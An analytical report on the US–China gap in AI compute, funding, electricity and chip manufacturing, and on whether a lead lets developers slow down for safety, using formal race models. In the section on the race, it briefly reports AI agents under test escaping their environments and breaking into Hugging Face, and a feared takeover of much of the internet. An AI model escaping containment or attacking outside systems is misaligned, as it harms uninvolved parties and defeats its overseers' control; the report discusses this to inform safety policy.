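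Huawei's Horinger data centre shows how much computing power China can gather in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips by August 2026, nearly three years after builders began clearing the land. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

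Even so, Horinger may be large enough to train a model like K3. If all its chips worked together on 16-bit arithmetic at 30% of their rated speed, they would do 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days, or two to four weeks with Cunningham's allowance for failures. In practice, the buildings may not work well as one system, and Huawei has other uses for the chips. But the calculation fits Heim's view that a country short of chips can still train one very good model.

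These examples are better evidence of China's ability to use its chips than of its ability to make them. Epoch AI believes Horinger contains Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, and LongCat's chips were probably 910Bs. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made most or even all of the processor dies for both types. The Ascend 950 will be a better test of China's manufacturing, because far more of it comes from Chinese factories.

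### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

China was trying to make its own chips long before the controls of October 2022. According to The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023), it began a research programme in 2006 that gave grants to makers of chipmaking equipment. Together, the recipients covered most types of machine a chip factory needs. CSIS notes that self-sufficiency in chips was already a top industrial policy before the United States restricted sales to the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019.

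Export controls made China's effort to make its own chips more urgent. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says the controls raised some prices and forced chip companies to cut jobs, but also prompted an all-out government effort to replace foreign products. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that their main effect was to speed up the use of Chinese equipment. A factory that could buy the best foreign machine had little reason to try a worse Chinese one. Once the controls forced it to, the Chinese manufacturer gained income and a customer who could report faults.

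Evidence from chip stacking partly supports this. Stacking depends on bonding machines, most of which anyone can still sell to China. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Chinese companies evidently still buy foreign machines when they can. But the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026, so the push for domestic equipment continues even without controls.

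Measuring the effect of the controls requires comparing Chinese chipmaking today with what it would have been without them. Comparing it with 2022 is not enough, because Chinese chipmaking would have improved anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against drawing conclusions from anecdotes about other industries, such as solar panels and electric cars, without working out what would have happened otherwise.

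The answer also depends on what self-sufficiency means. The controls have probably increased the share of Chinese machines in Chinese factories and of Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. But they have probably reduced the number of good AI chips those factories can make, because SMIC would otherwise have been able to buy EUV machines. Without the controls, Huawei might have made far more chips while depending more on foreign suppliers. China is probably more independent than it would have been, but has less computing power. That could change once its own machines work well, so it is too early to know the long-run effect.

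### When China might catch up

Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch Nvidia by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, China would multiply its silicon for high-bandwidth memory 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei might then produce chips with the computing power of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

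That scenario implies that Huawei's output grows about fourfold a year from 2028. If that growth continued while Nvidia's output doubled each year, Huawei would close a hundredfold gap in ln(100) / ln(4/2), or about 6.6 years, which would be around 2035. If Huawei's output only tripled each year, it would take until about 2039. Both rates would be very hard to sustain for that long, so parity soon after 2030 is unlikely.

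These dates assume that Nvidia's suppliers keep expanding and that the United States and its allies keep restricting China's access to chipmaking machines. A slump in demand for AI would slow Nvidia. Looser controls would help SMIC and CXMT, while stricter ones could hold them back further, since both still rely on foreign machines.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues from economic history that performance gaps caused by export controls rarely last long. This may be true over decades, but the paper also mentions Chinese plans to ship HBM3 by 2026, a target CXMT seems to have missed.

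Huawei has also done better than forecasters expected. In December 2025, McGuire treated 800,000 Ascend chips as a very aggressive assumption for Huawei's 2025 output, double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. But even with 800,000 chips, McGuire put Huawei at only about 5% of Nvidia's output, so doubling the estimates for Huawei barely changes how the two companies compare.

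## Money, electricity and the record of other countries

In 2025 and 2026, Chinese developers ran short of chips before they ran short of money. If they could have bought chips freely, money would probably soon have become the limit. Electricity delays data centres more in the United States than in China. Several other countries can buy the best chips or make parts that every AI chip needs, yet their developers have stayed behind China's.

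### How much each country spends

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round that year was more than three times the Chinese total. These figures cover deals such as venture capital for companies that have raised over $1.5 million since 2013, so they mostly measure how easily start-ups find backers.

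These figures leave out China's guidance funds, which invest public money in industries the government wants to build up. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or about $8 billion a year. Adding $8 billion to China's total for 2025 would cut the American advantage from 23:1 to 14:1. The true figure for 2025 may be higher, since state investors have led some of the sector's largest funding rounds, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

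The figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own budgets, which matters more for compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own about 71% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, all had large and profitable businesses before the AI boom. According to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, 13 Chinese companies will spend about $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, while American companies will spend around $800 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September, though some of that was for other purposes, such as Amazon's warehouses.

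Dollar figures probably understate what China gets for its spending. Goldman Sachs, in a note on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, says that data centres cost far less to build in China and that the state pays for more of them. The government plans to invest 2 trillion yuan, or about $300 billion, in computing networks between 2026 and 2030.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
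| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $286 billion | $12 billion | 23 |
| Private investment, 2013 to 2025 | $757 billion | $132 billion | 6 |
| Spending on AI infrastructure, 2026 | about $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 |
| The same, with a fifth of China's state plan added | about $800 billion | about $200 billion | 4 |
| Yearly revenue from AI models, mid-2026 | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic only) | $11 billion | 10 |

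The fourth row adds the state's money to Rhodium Group's figure, which may already include some of it, so the true ratio is probably between four and six. The sevenfold gap in compute is much closer to that range than to the 23-fold gap in private investment.

The revenue gap is wider than the spending gap. Epoch AI (2026) finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, and that the two American companies' combined revenue grew from a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports Rhodium Group's estimate that all Chinese AI models bring in $10.7 billion a year in revenue, which is under 8% of what Chinese companies are spending on AI infrastructure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is about 13% of American spending, so companies in both countries are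 paying for most of their expansion from other sources.

American companies raise money for computing power more easily than Chinese ones. The five large owners of compute borrowed a net $163 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly through long-term bonds. Chinese companies have not yet turned to bonds. They rely on bank loans and share sales, and selling shares is harder when prices fall. Shanghai's STAR 50 index of technology companies fell 43% between late July and November. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in the second quarter while its profit fell 75%, and it then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

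### Less money or blocked purchases

China could have less compute because its companies spend less or because American controls keep them from buying what they want. The AI Futures Project offers a rough way to separate the two. It estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that the controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. Together these give the gap in compute bought that year:

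R = 4 (spending) × 1.6 (price) = 6.4

This is close to the measured ratio of seven. If the United States lifted the controls and Chinese budgets stayed the same, R would fall to 4. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that would cut China's lag from nine months to a little under seven. On these figures, money explains most of the gap.

But the controls also limit how much Chinese companies spend. Rhodium Group found that Tencent's capital spending drifted down in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Alibaba, which designs its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad, did not have the same problem. Rhodium Group expected spending to accelerate in 2026, partly because SMIC was supplying more chips and Nvidia's H200 seemed to be getting easier to buy. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, though. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid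 AI boom*, mentions rising memory costs as well as a larger budget for domestic chips.

If money is the limit, Chinese companies would spend about as much after the controls were lifted as before, but get about 1.6 times as much compute. If chips are the limit, their spending would jump within a few months and keep rising until they ran out of cash or credit.

The United States came close to testing how many chips Chinese companies would buy when it allowed some H200 sales in 2026. The companies reportedly ordered two million. If each chip cost $30,000, those orders were worth $60 billion, nearly as much as the 13 companies in Rhodium Group's survey spent on all AI infrastructure in 2025. We don't know how many they would have paid for, because buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need and the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. Still, companies that had run out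 of money probably would not have ordered so many.

DeepSeek seems to be short of both money and chips. "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models," its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to Jiemian News's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, as Global Neighbours reports. According to a transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, published in 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), Liang told investors in May that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. If DeepSeek spent half of its new money on chips at the H100's launch price of $34,000, it could buy about 109,000, over five times the number in the transcript. It would still need far more money to match OpenAI, which was already using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

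Other Chinese companies would probably also buy heavily at first and then run short of money. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group report, told The New York Times that limits on finance would be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. Figures from the investment bank Jefferies support him. Over the past four quarters, Chinese cloud companies' capital spending came to 111% of their cloud revenue, compared with 119% for American ones, according to 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). Chinese companies are therefore already spending almost as much relative to revenue, but their businesses are much smaller. The state could cover the shortfall, but Rhodium Group expects it to keep favouring chipmakers over AI developers.

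### Whether electricity limits the United States

China's generating capacity grew by an average of 9.7% a year between 2010 and 2025, compared with 1.7% in the United States, according to Chinese government figures in *Chinas Stromerzeugungskapazität übersteigt erstmals vier Terawatt* (陈, 2026). In 2025 China added about 550 gigawatts and the United States 53, according to *AI电力战决定胜负 中国2025新增容量近美10倍* (中财网, 2026).

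Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, so a ratio of ten to one exaggerates the difference in usable electricity. Across all types of plant, Chinese generators ran for the equivalent of 1,392 hours at full power in the first half of 2026, or 32% of the time, according to figures in Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). But even if the plants added in 2025 averaged 15% of their maximum output, they would supply about 80 gigawatts. That is more than the new American plants could produce at full power, and nearly three times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

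China also has plenty of buildings to put chips in. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that it will have over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds at the end of 2026, compared with 56 in the United States. Other estimates of the Chinese figure differ by a factor of up to 15. If the paper's estimate is right, China has more than two-fifths of America's data centre capacity but only about a seventh of its AI compute, so neither power nor buildings can be holding China back.

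The American problem is mostly getting power to the right place. A company can build a data centre in one or two years, but connecting it to the grid often takes longer. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consultancy Grid Strategies, told Fortune (2026) that the power industry had "got out of practice" at building after 25 years of nearly flat demand. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) describes local shortages of capacity and connections rather than a national shortage of electricity. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* likewise finds that planned American power plants look sufficient on paper, though data centres may take up nearly half of what they add.

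Developers have a strong incentive to get around these delays, because electricity is cheap compared with chips. A chip and its equipment need about two kilowatts, which costs about $1,400 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars and quickly becomes outdated, so a company would lose more by leaving it unused for a year than by paying double for power. Many companies are therefore planning their own gas plants. Chacko reports in *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* that proposals for gas plants to serve American data centres nearly doubled in the first half of 2026. A shortage of turbines has pushed some developers to use engines that pollute more.

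So far, power has slowed American growth without stopping it. The capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. CNAS thought chips had replaced electricity as the tighter limit by 2026, and the AI Futures Project does not expect energy to be a big obstacle in 2027 or 2028. But CEPA, a Washington think tank, published the view that electricity increasingly limits how much compute the United States can use. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, which could reflect a shortage of either chips or electricity.

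Electricity could become a harder limit later in the decade. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from a group that wants Europe to build more data centres, expects the world to have about 370 gigawatts of AI compute in 2031, with a little under 70% of it, or around 250 gigawatts, in the United States. Allianz expects all American data centres to use about 9% of the country's electricity in 2030, which is roughly 45 gigawatts on average. These forecasts are too far apart for both to be right. If Allianz is closer, either the world will have fewer AI chips than *Compute Forecast* expects, or many of them will have to go to countries with more spare power.

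### Countries that make essential parts

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have never had a frontier model, although the chip supply chain depends on their companies. Japan has never had one either, although it supplies many of the chemicals, wafers and machines that chip factories use.

Taiwan's own efforts have been small. In March 2025, Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, announced FoxBrain, a model it made by further training Meta's eight-month-old Llama 3.1 on 120 H100s for about four weeks. That took about 3% of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for V3. The Dutch government put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, a public model for the Dutch language. ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral in September 2025.

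South Korea has tried harder. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage all train their own models, and in 2025 the government began a contest to develop national models, though its target was only 95% of the performance of the world's best. Japanese companies such as NTT and Preferred Networks have mostly built smaller models that specialise in Japanese.

A country that makes chips does not automatically get to use them. Taiwanese developers have to buy Nvidia's chips like anyone else, and investors have provided little money. Private investors put $1.8 billion into South Korean AI companies in 2025 and $1.1 billion into Japanese ones, according to Stanford HAI. Taiwan and the Netherlands were not among its top fifteen countries, so each probably received less than $1 billion. Running a chip factory also takes different skills from training a model.

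### Countries that buy or host chips

The United Arab Emirates tried early on to use its wealth to build a leading model. In September 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia GPUs rented from Amazon. Falcon was the largest open-weight model at the time. It took about four times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 but scored only slightly higher on common tests. It was roughly as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier in the first version of ChatGPT. Falcon shows how inefficiently a developer can use compute, although the institute also had few chips by the standards of leading developers.

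The Gulf states have since put more effort into hosting data centres. Europe 2031 lists an announced five-gigawatt site in the Emirates and three announced sites in Saudi Arabia that total 3.5 gigawatts. The Saudi state company Humain, which also develops Arabic models, agreed a $5 billion deal with Amazon in 2025. Announced projects may not be completed, and in April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

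Local developers may not get to use most of the chips either. CEPA reports that when the US government considered letting the Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, it focused on where the chips would be, who would run them and what obligations would come with them. A Gulf data centre that an American company runs for American developers adds to the American lead in models.

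The Emirates have done better at using AI than at building it. Stanford HAI found that 54% of their population used generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States, which ranked 24th. This supports Jeffrey Ding's distinction between leading in a technology and spreading it, and shows that a country can adopt AI widely without a frontier model of its own.

France is a better test because it has talent and electricity and can buy chips freely. It exports nuclear power, and former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. This was more computing hardware than DeepSeek had used for V3 a year earlier, yet Large 3 ranked behind several Chinese open models at release. It also launched without a reasoning version, a year after OpenAI had released o1 in full, though Mistral had made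 smaller reasoning models.

Export controls cannot explain why Mistral used so few chips. French AI companies raised $4.4 billion from private investors in 2025, about 1.5% of the American total. Unlike Google DeepMind, Mistral also had no rich parent company to lend it data centres. Chinese developers had worse access to chips but more money, and they got closer to the frontier than Mistral did.

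The European Union wants to use public money to narrow this gap. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly that much every ten days in the third quarter of 2026. If all five sites opened with chips as fast as Nvidia's 2026 average, they would together have almost two million H100-equivalents, shared by many companies and universities. OpenAI alone was using slightly fewer than that at the end of 2025.

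Private projects may add more. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe will have about two gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026 and nearly 21 by 2031 if companies build most of what they have announced, with over a third of it in France. Even then, Europe's share of the world's AI compute would stay at about 5%, because other regions are expanding just as fast.

### What frontier developers have had in common

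The table compares the developers that have led Epoch AI's index since 2023 with countries that never reached the frontier.

| Input | Did every frontier developer have it? | Countries that had it without reaching the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| One of the largest stocks of chips of its time | Yes | None outside the United States |
| Billions of dollars to spend | Yes | China, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates |
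| Researchers experienced with large models | Yes | China, France |
| Freedom to buy the best chips | Yes | France, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Factories for advanced chips or the machines they need, at home | No | Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Plentiful electricity | No | China, France |

A large stock of chips is the only input here that every frontier developer had and no country outside the United States did. This is only weak evidence that chips decide who leads, because the frontier developers are all American and also share American investors, cloud companies, universities and immigration rules. The same comparison would make any of those look necessary. The developers' large stocks of chips are also partly a result of their success.

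Chinese developers came within several months of the frontier with about a seventh of America's compute and far less private investment. A country evidently does not need as many chips as the leader to be a close second, but it may need more money and experienced developers than France or Japan has had.

None of the other countries has had a huge stock of chips, so we can't learn from them whether one would be enough. The closest evidence comes from the United States, where Meta has had plenty of chips and still trailed. The Emirates could provide a better test. A five-gigawatt site with the average computing power per gigawatt of AI data centres at the end of 2025 would hold the equivalent of about 2.9 million H100s, more than any single developer was using then. If an Emirati developer used the whole site for a few years and still produced mediocre models, compute would clearly not be enough.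 If OpenAI or another American company used most of it, we would learn little about the Emirates.

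## Whether a lead in chips makes developers more careful

A lead in chips gives a developer room to be careful only if its closest rival is well behind, and the closest rivals of the leading American developers are other American developers. The American lead over China is also short compared with the time safety work may need. Some American companies slowed down a little in late 2026, but they seem to have been reacting more to dangerous behaviour by AI systems than to any change in the gap with China.

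### Two views of a lead

People who want the United States to stay ahead often see its lead as extra time for developers to be careful. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can use up to six months to test its models and protect them from theft, and still finish first. A large gap also gives the rival less reason to cut corners on safety, because doing so would not be enough to win. In *2028*, Anthropic says that America and its allies start from such a strong position that their main task is to avoid wasting it.

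Others think the attempt to get ahead makes everyone hurry. Leaders don't know how long their lead will last, so they use it to move faster, and followers speed up in response. On this view, a narrow or uncertain lead is the most dangerous, because both sides think slightly less caution could decide the result.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, concedes part of the second argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that a company can do more to pull its rivals towards safer practices if it is in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly for six years, but he still thinks its strategy is right.

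### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

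The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures hostility between teams. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the gap between the best two teams is Δ. To win, the second team has to be less safe than the leader by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team gets a payoff of just under s − Δ by overtaking and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

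s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can be this safe and still win, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e:

| Gap between the best two teams (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

In this model, a large lead makes the race much safer, consistent with the first view, but a narrow lead is close to the worst case, consistent with the second. Halving the hostility between the teams improves safety exactly as much as doubling the lead.

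More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. If μ is no larger than e, the average chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). When μ and e both equal 1, the chance is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Knowing more about the race also tends to make it more dangerous. The next table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1:

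| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. If it doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, it has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average. But when hostility between teams is low and so is μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win.

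The argument about chips depends partly on μ, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets as the difficulty of building the AI compared with making it fully safe. If μ is close to 0, skimping on safety decides the race and nobody takes precautions. If chips set the pace, μ is probably high, because a developer can't make up for a large shortage of chips by skipping tests. People who think chips are decisive therefore have some reason to expect a safer race.

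### Where other models disagree

The race in *Racing to the Precipice* has a finishing line, and a team far enough ahead can afford to be careful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead gives each country a payoff equal to its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

U = m_own − ψ × m_rival

With this payoff, another unit of capability is worth as much to a country far ahead as to one far behind. No lead is therefore large enough for the leader to relax, and both countries cut safety to the minimum. Which model fits better depends on whether someone can win the AI competition outright. People who expect the first superintelligent AI to settle everything are describing the first model, while those who expect a long military and commercial contest are describing something closer to the second.

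The models also differ in who suffers when a developer takes risks. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers spend resources on safety and move at normal speed, while careless ones move faster but bear the risk of disaster themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), any firm's research adds to a danger that all firms share. Recent events look more like the second case. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test.

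*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also casts doubt on the idea that ignorance is safer. It models two firms that agree to slow down and can each respond if the other breaks the agreement. Each firm sees its rival's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy does less harm because teams choose their level of safety once and have no agreement to keep.

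American developers are keeping their best models to themselves for longer. That may be a sensible precaution, but it also makes it harder for rivals to tell whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. Independent evaluators working inside each company could reduce this problem.

Most of these models represent time only crudely. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team can have complete safety if it gives up enough speed. In reality, nobody may yet know how to make a very capable AI safe, and finding out could take longer than any lead. If the work takes two years, a leader that is seven months ahead can finish less than a third of it before its rival catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes an exception, a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which developers learn more by waiting, which gives the leader an extra reason to wait.

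### The closest rivals are American

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the gap between the best and second-best teams matters most. In September 2026 the top two teams, OpenAI and Anthropic, were both American. Their best models were two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Kimi K3 about seven points further back.

American developers are also close to one another in compute. OpenAI was using about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that puts OpenAI less than two months ahead, compared with nine months for America's sevenfold lead over China. Both companies can buy the best chips, so export controls don't widen the gap between them.

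China could still put more pressure on the leader if it is the more hostile rival. Armstrong and colleagues mention that hostility could differ between teams but do not work out the results. By the same reasoning as before, the rival with the smallest ratio of gap to hostility (Δ/e) would limit the leader's safety. Suppose an American rival has a gap of 0.1 and a hostility of 0.2, and a Chinese rival has a gap of 0.3 and a hostility of 1. Their ratios are 0.5 and 0.3, so China sets the limit and the chance of disaster is 70%. If export controls widened the Chinese gap to 0.8, the chance of disaster would fall to 50%. Widening it further would not help, because the American rival would now set the limit.

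These numbers are invented, but they show how a national lead could help and still leave most of the problem unsolved. American companies also compete for reasons unrelated to China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a race for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown.

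A single company has little reason to stop on its own. In a statement quoted by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic said that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that is missing. Companies can't easily agree to slow down together either. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

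### What developers and officials did as the gap changed

If a lead makes developers more careful, we would expect them to hurry when China seems close and take more care when it falls behind. Their behavior since January 2025 only partly fits this pattern.

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on X that his company would bring some releases forward. Amodei responded that DeepSeek's progress made export controls "even more existentially important" than a week earlier. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. But fear of R1 can't have been why the American government changed course, because President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day R1 came out.

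The reaction in July 2026 was more mixed. On the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. Twelve days later, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary. They asked just after many people had said that China had almost caught up, which should have been the worst time to make such a request.

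Amodei published his first call for a slower pace on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American developers endorsed the idea within nine hours. Amodei gave two reasons, neither related to a larger lead over China. AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. He feared that such a group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

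Officials were slower to respond. PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. The developers signed a voluntary agreement at the White House at the end of September, but there were still no new laws by early December, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

In November, Chinese companies warned that American rules on overseas data centres would delay their models, so the gap seemed likely to widen. Anthropic then made its biggest sacrifices so far. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, a pause in the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and a move of over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work.

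A larger lead may have made these steps easier, but it is hard to credit the lead with causing them. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, before the new chip rule. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. In November, the US government tightened chip controls rather than passing safety rules.

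Nobody seems to have counted how often people cite China to oppose regulation or delay, but examples are easy to find. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) uses Trump's posts about winning the AI race to oppose the September plan. Amodei also uses the argument, but against stopping altogether, not against regulation, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

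### The November proposal

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, let government agencies or licensed outsiders test it, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training as well as its release.

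The newest part would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to keep AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can check them. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though it can use the model for safety work immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could grow over time.

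The proposal depends on a lead over China because an American law would not bind Chinese companies. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's answer is that the United States is far enough ahead that it can take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. His September plan had already combined a slowdown at home with chip restrictions, and Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry objected to it.

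*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress. The table also includes an estimate from Astral Codex Ten that most concrete safety demands would set the United States back 1 or 2% in its race with China. If that means 2% less compute, the delay would be about three days with compute growing 12-fold a year.

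| Measure | Delay to AI progress |
|---|---|
| Safety rules that cost 2% of compute | about 3 days |
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining one model | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait after each new frontier model | 2 to 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | 2 to 5 months |
| The extra time Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years |
| The slowdown Lifland thinks is necessary | many years |

Waiting delays a company less than one might expect, because it can keep doing research with its previous AI model. Lifland's figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and he thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

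A lead of four to nine months easily covers the first three rows. If the lead is only four months, a 60- to 90-day wait could use up most of it. The lead is too short for the last two rows. Amodei says the United States is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, yet he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. To gain that much time, the United States would need a much longer lead, or China would have to slow down too.

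If the United States slowed its AI development, China might slow down too, even without an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would hold Chinese companies back because they would have weaker American models to learn from. If this kind of learning, called distillation, helps them as much as some estimates suggest, a delay in American progress would shorten the US lead by noticeably less than the length of the delay.

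### Slowing down without losing the lead

A lead in chips may be more useful for safety than a lead in time. A developer that stops for six months uses up a six-month lead. A developer with more chips than its rival can slow down to the rival's speed and stay ahead for as long as it has more chips.

Parrack (2026) makes this case in detail in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He puts America's compute lead over China at nine to one, and estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If the two were equally capable, the American developer might be able to do research 1.9 times as fast. If it slowed to the Chinese developer's speed, progress that would have taken it a year would take almost two, and the gap between them would stay the same.

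The United States would also have more chips left for other uses. If China put half its compute into research and American developers together used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI in its economy and armed forces. If four American developers each used as much as China did for research, the United States would have 14 times as much left.

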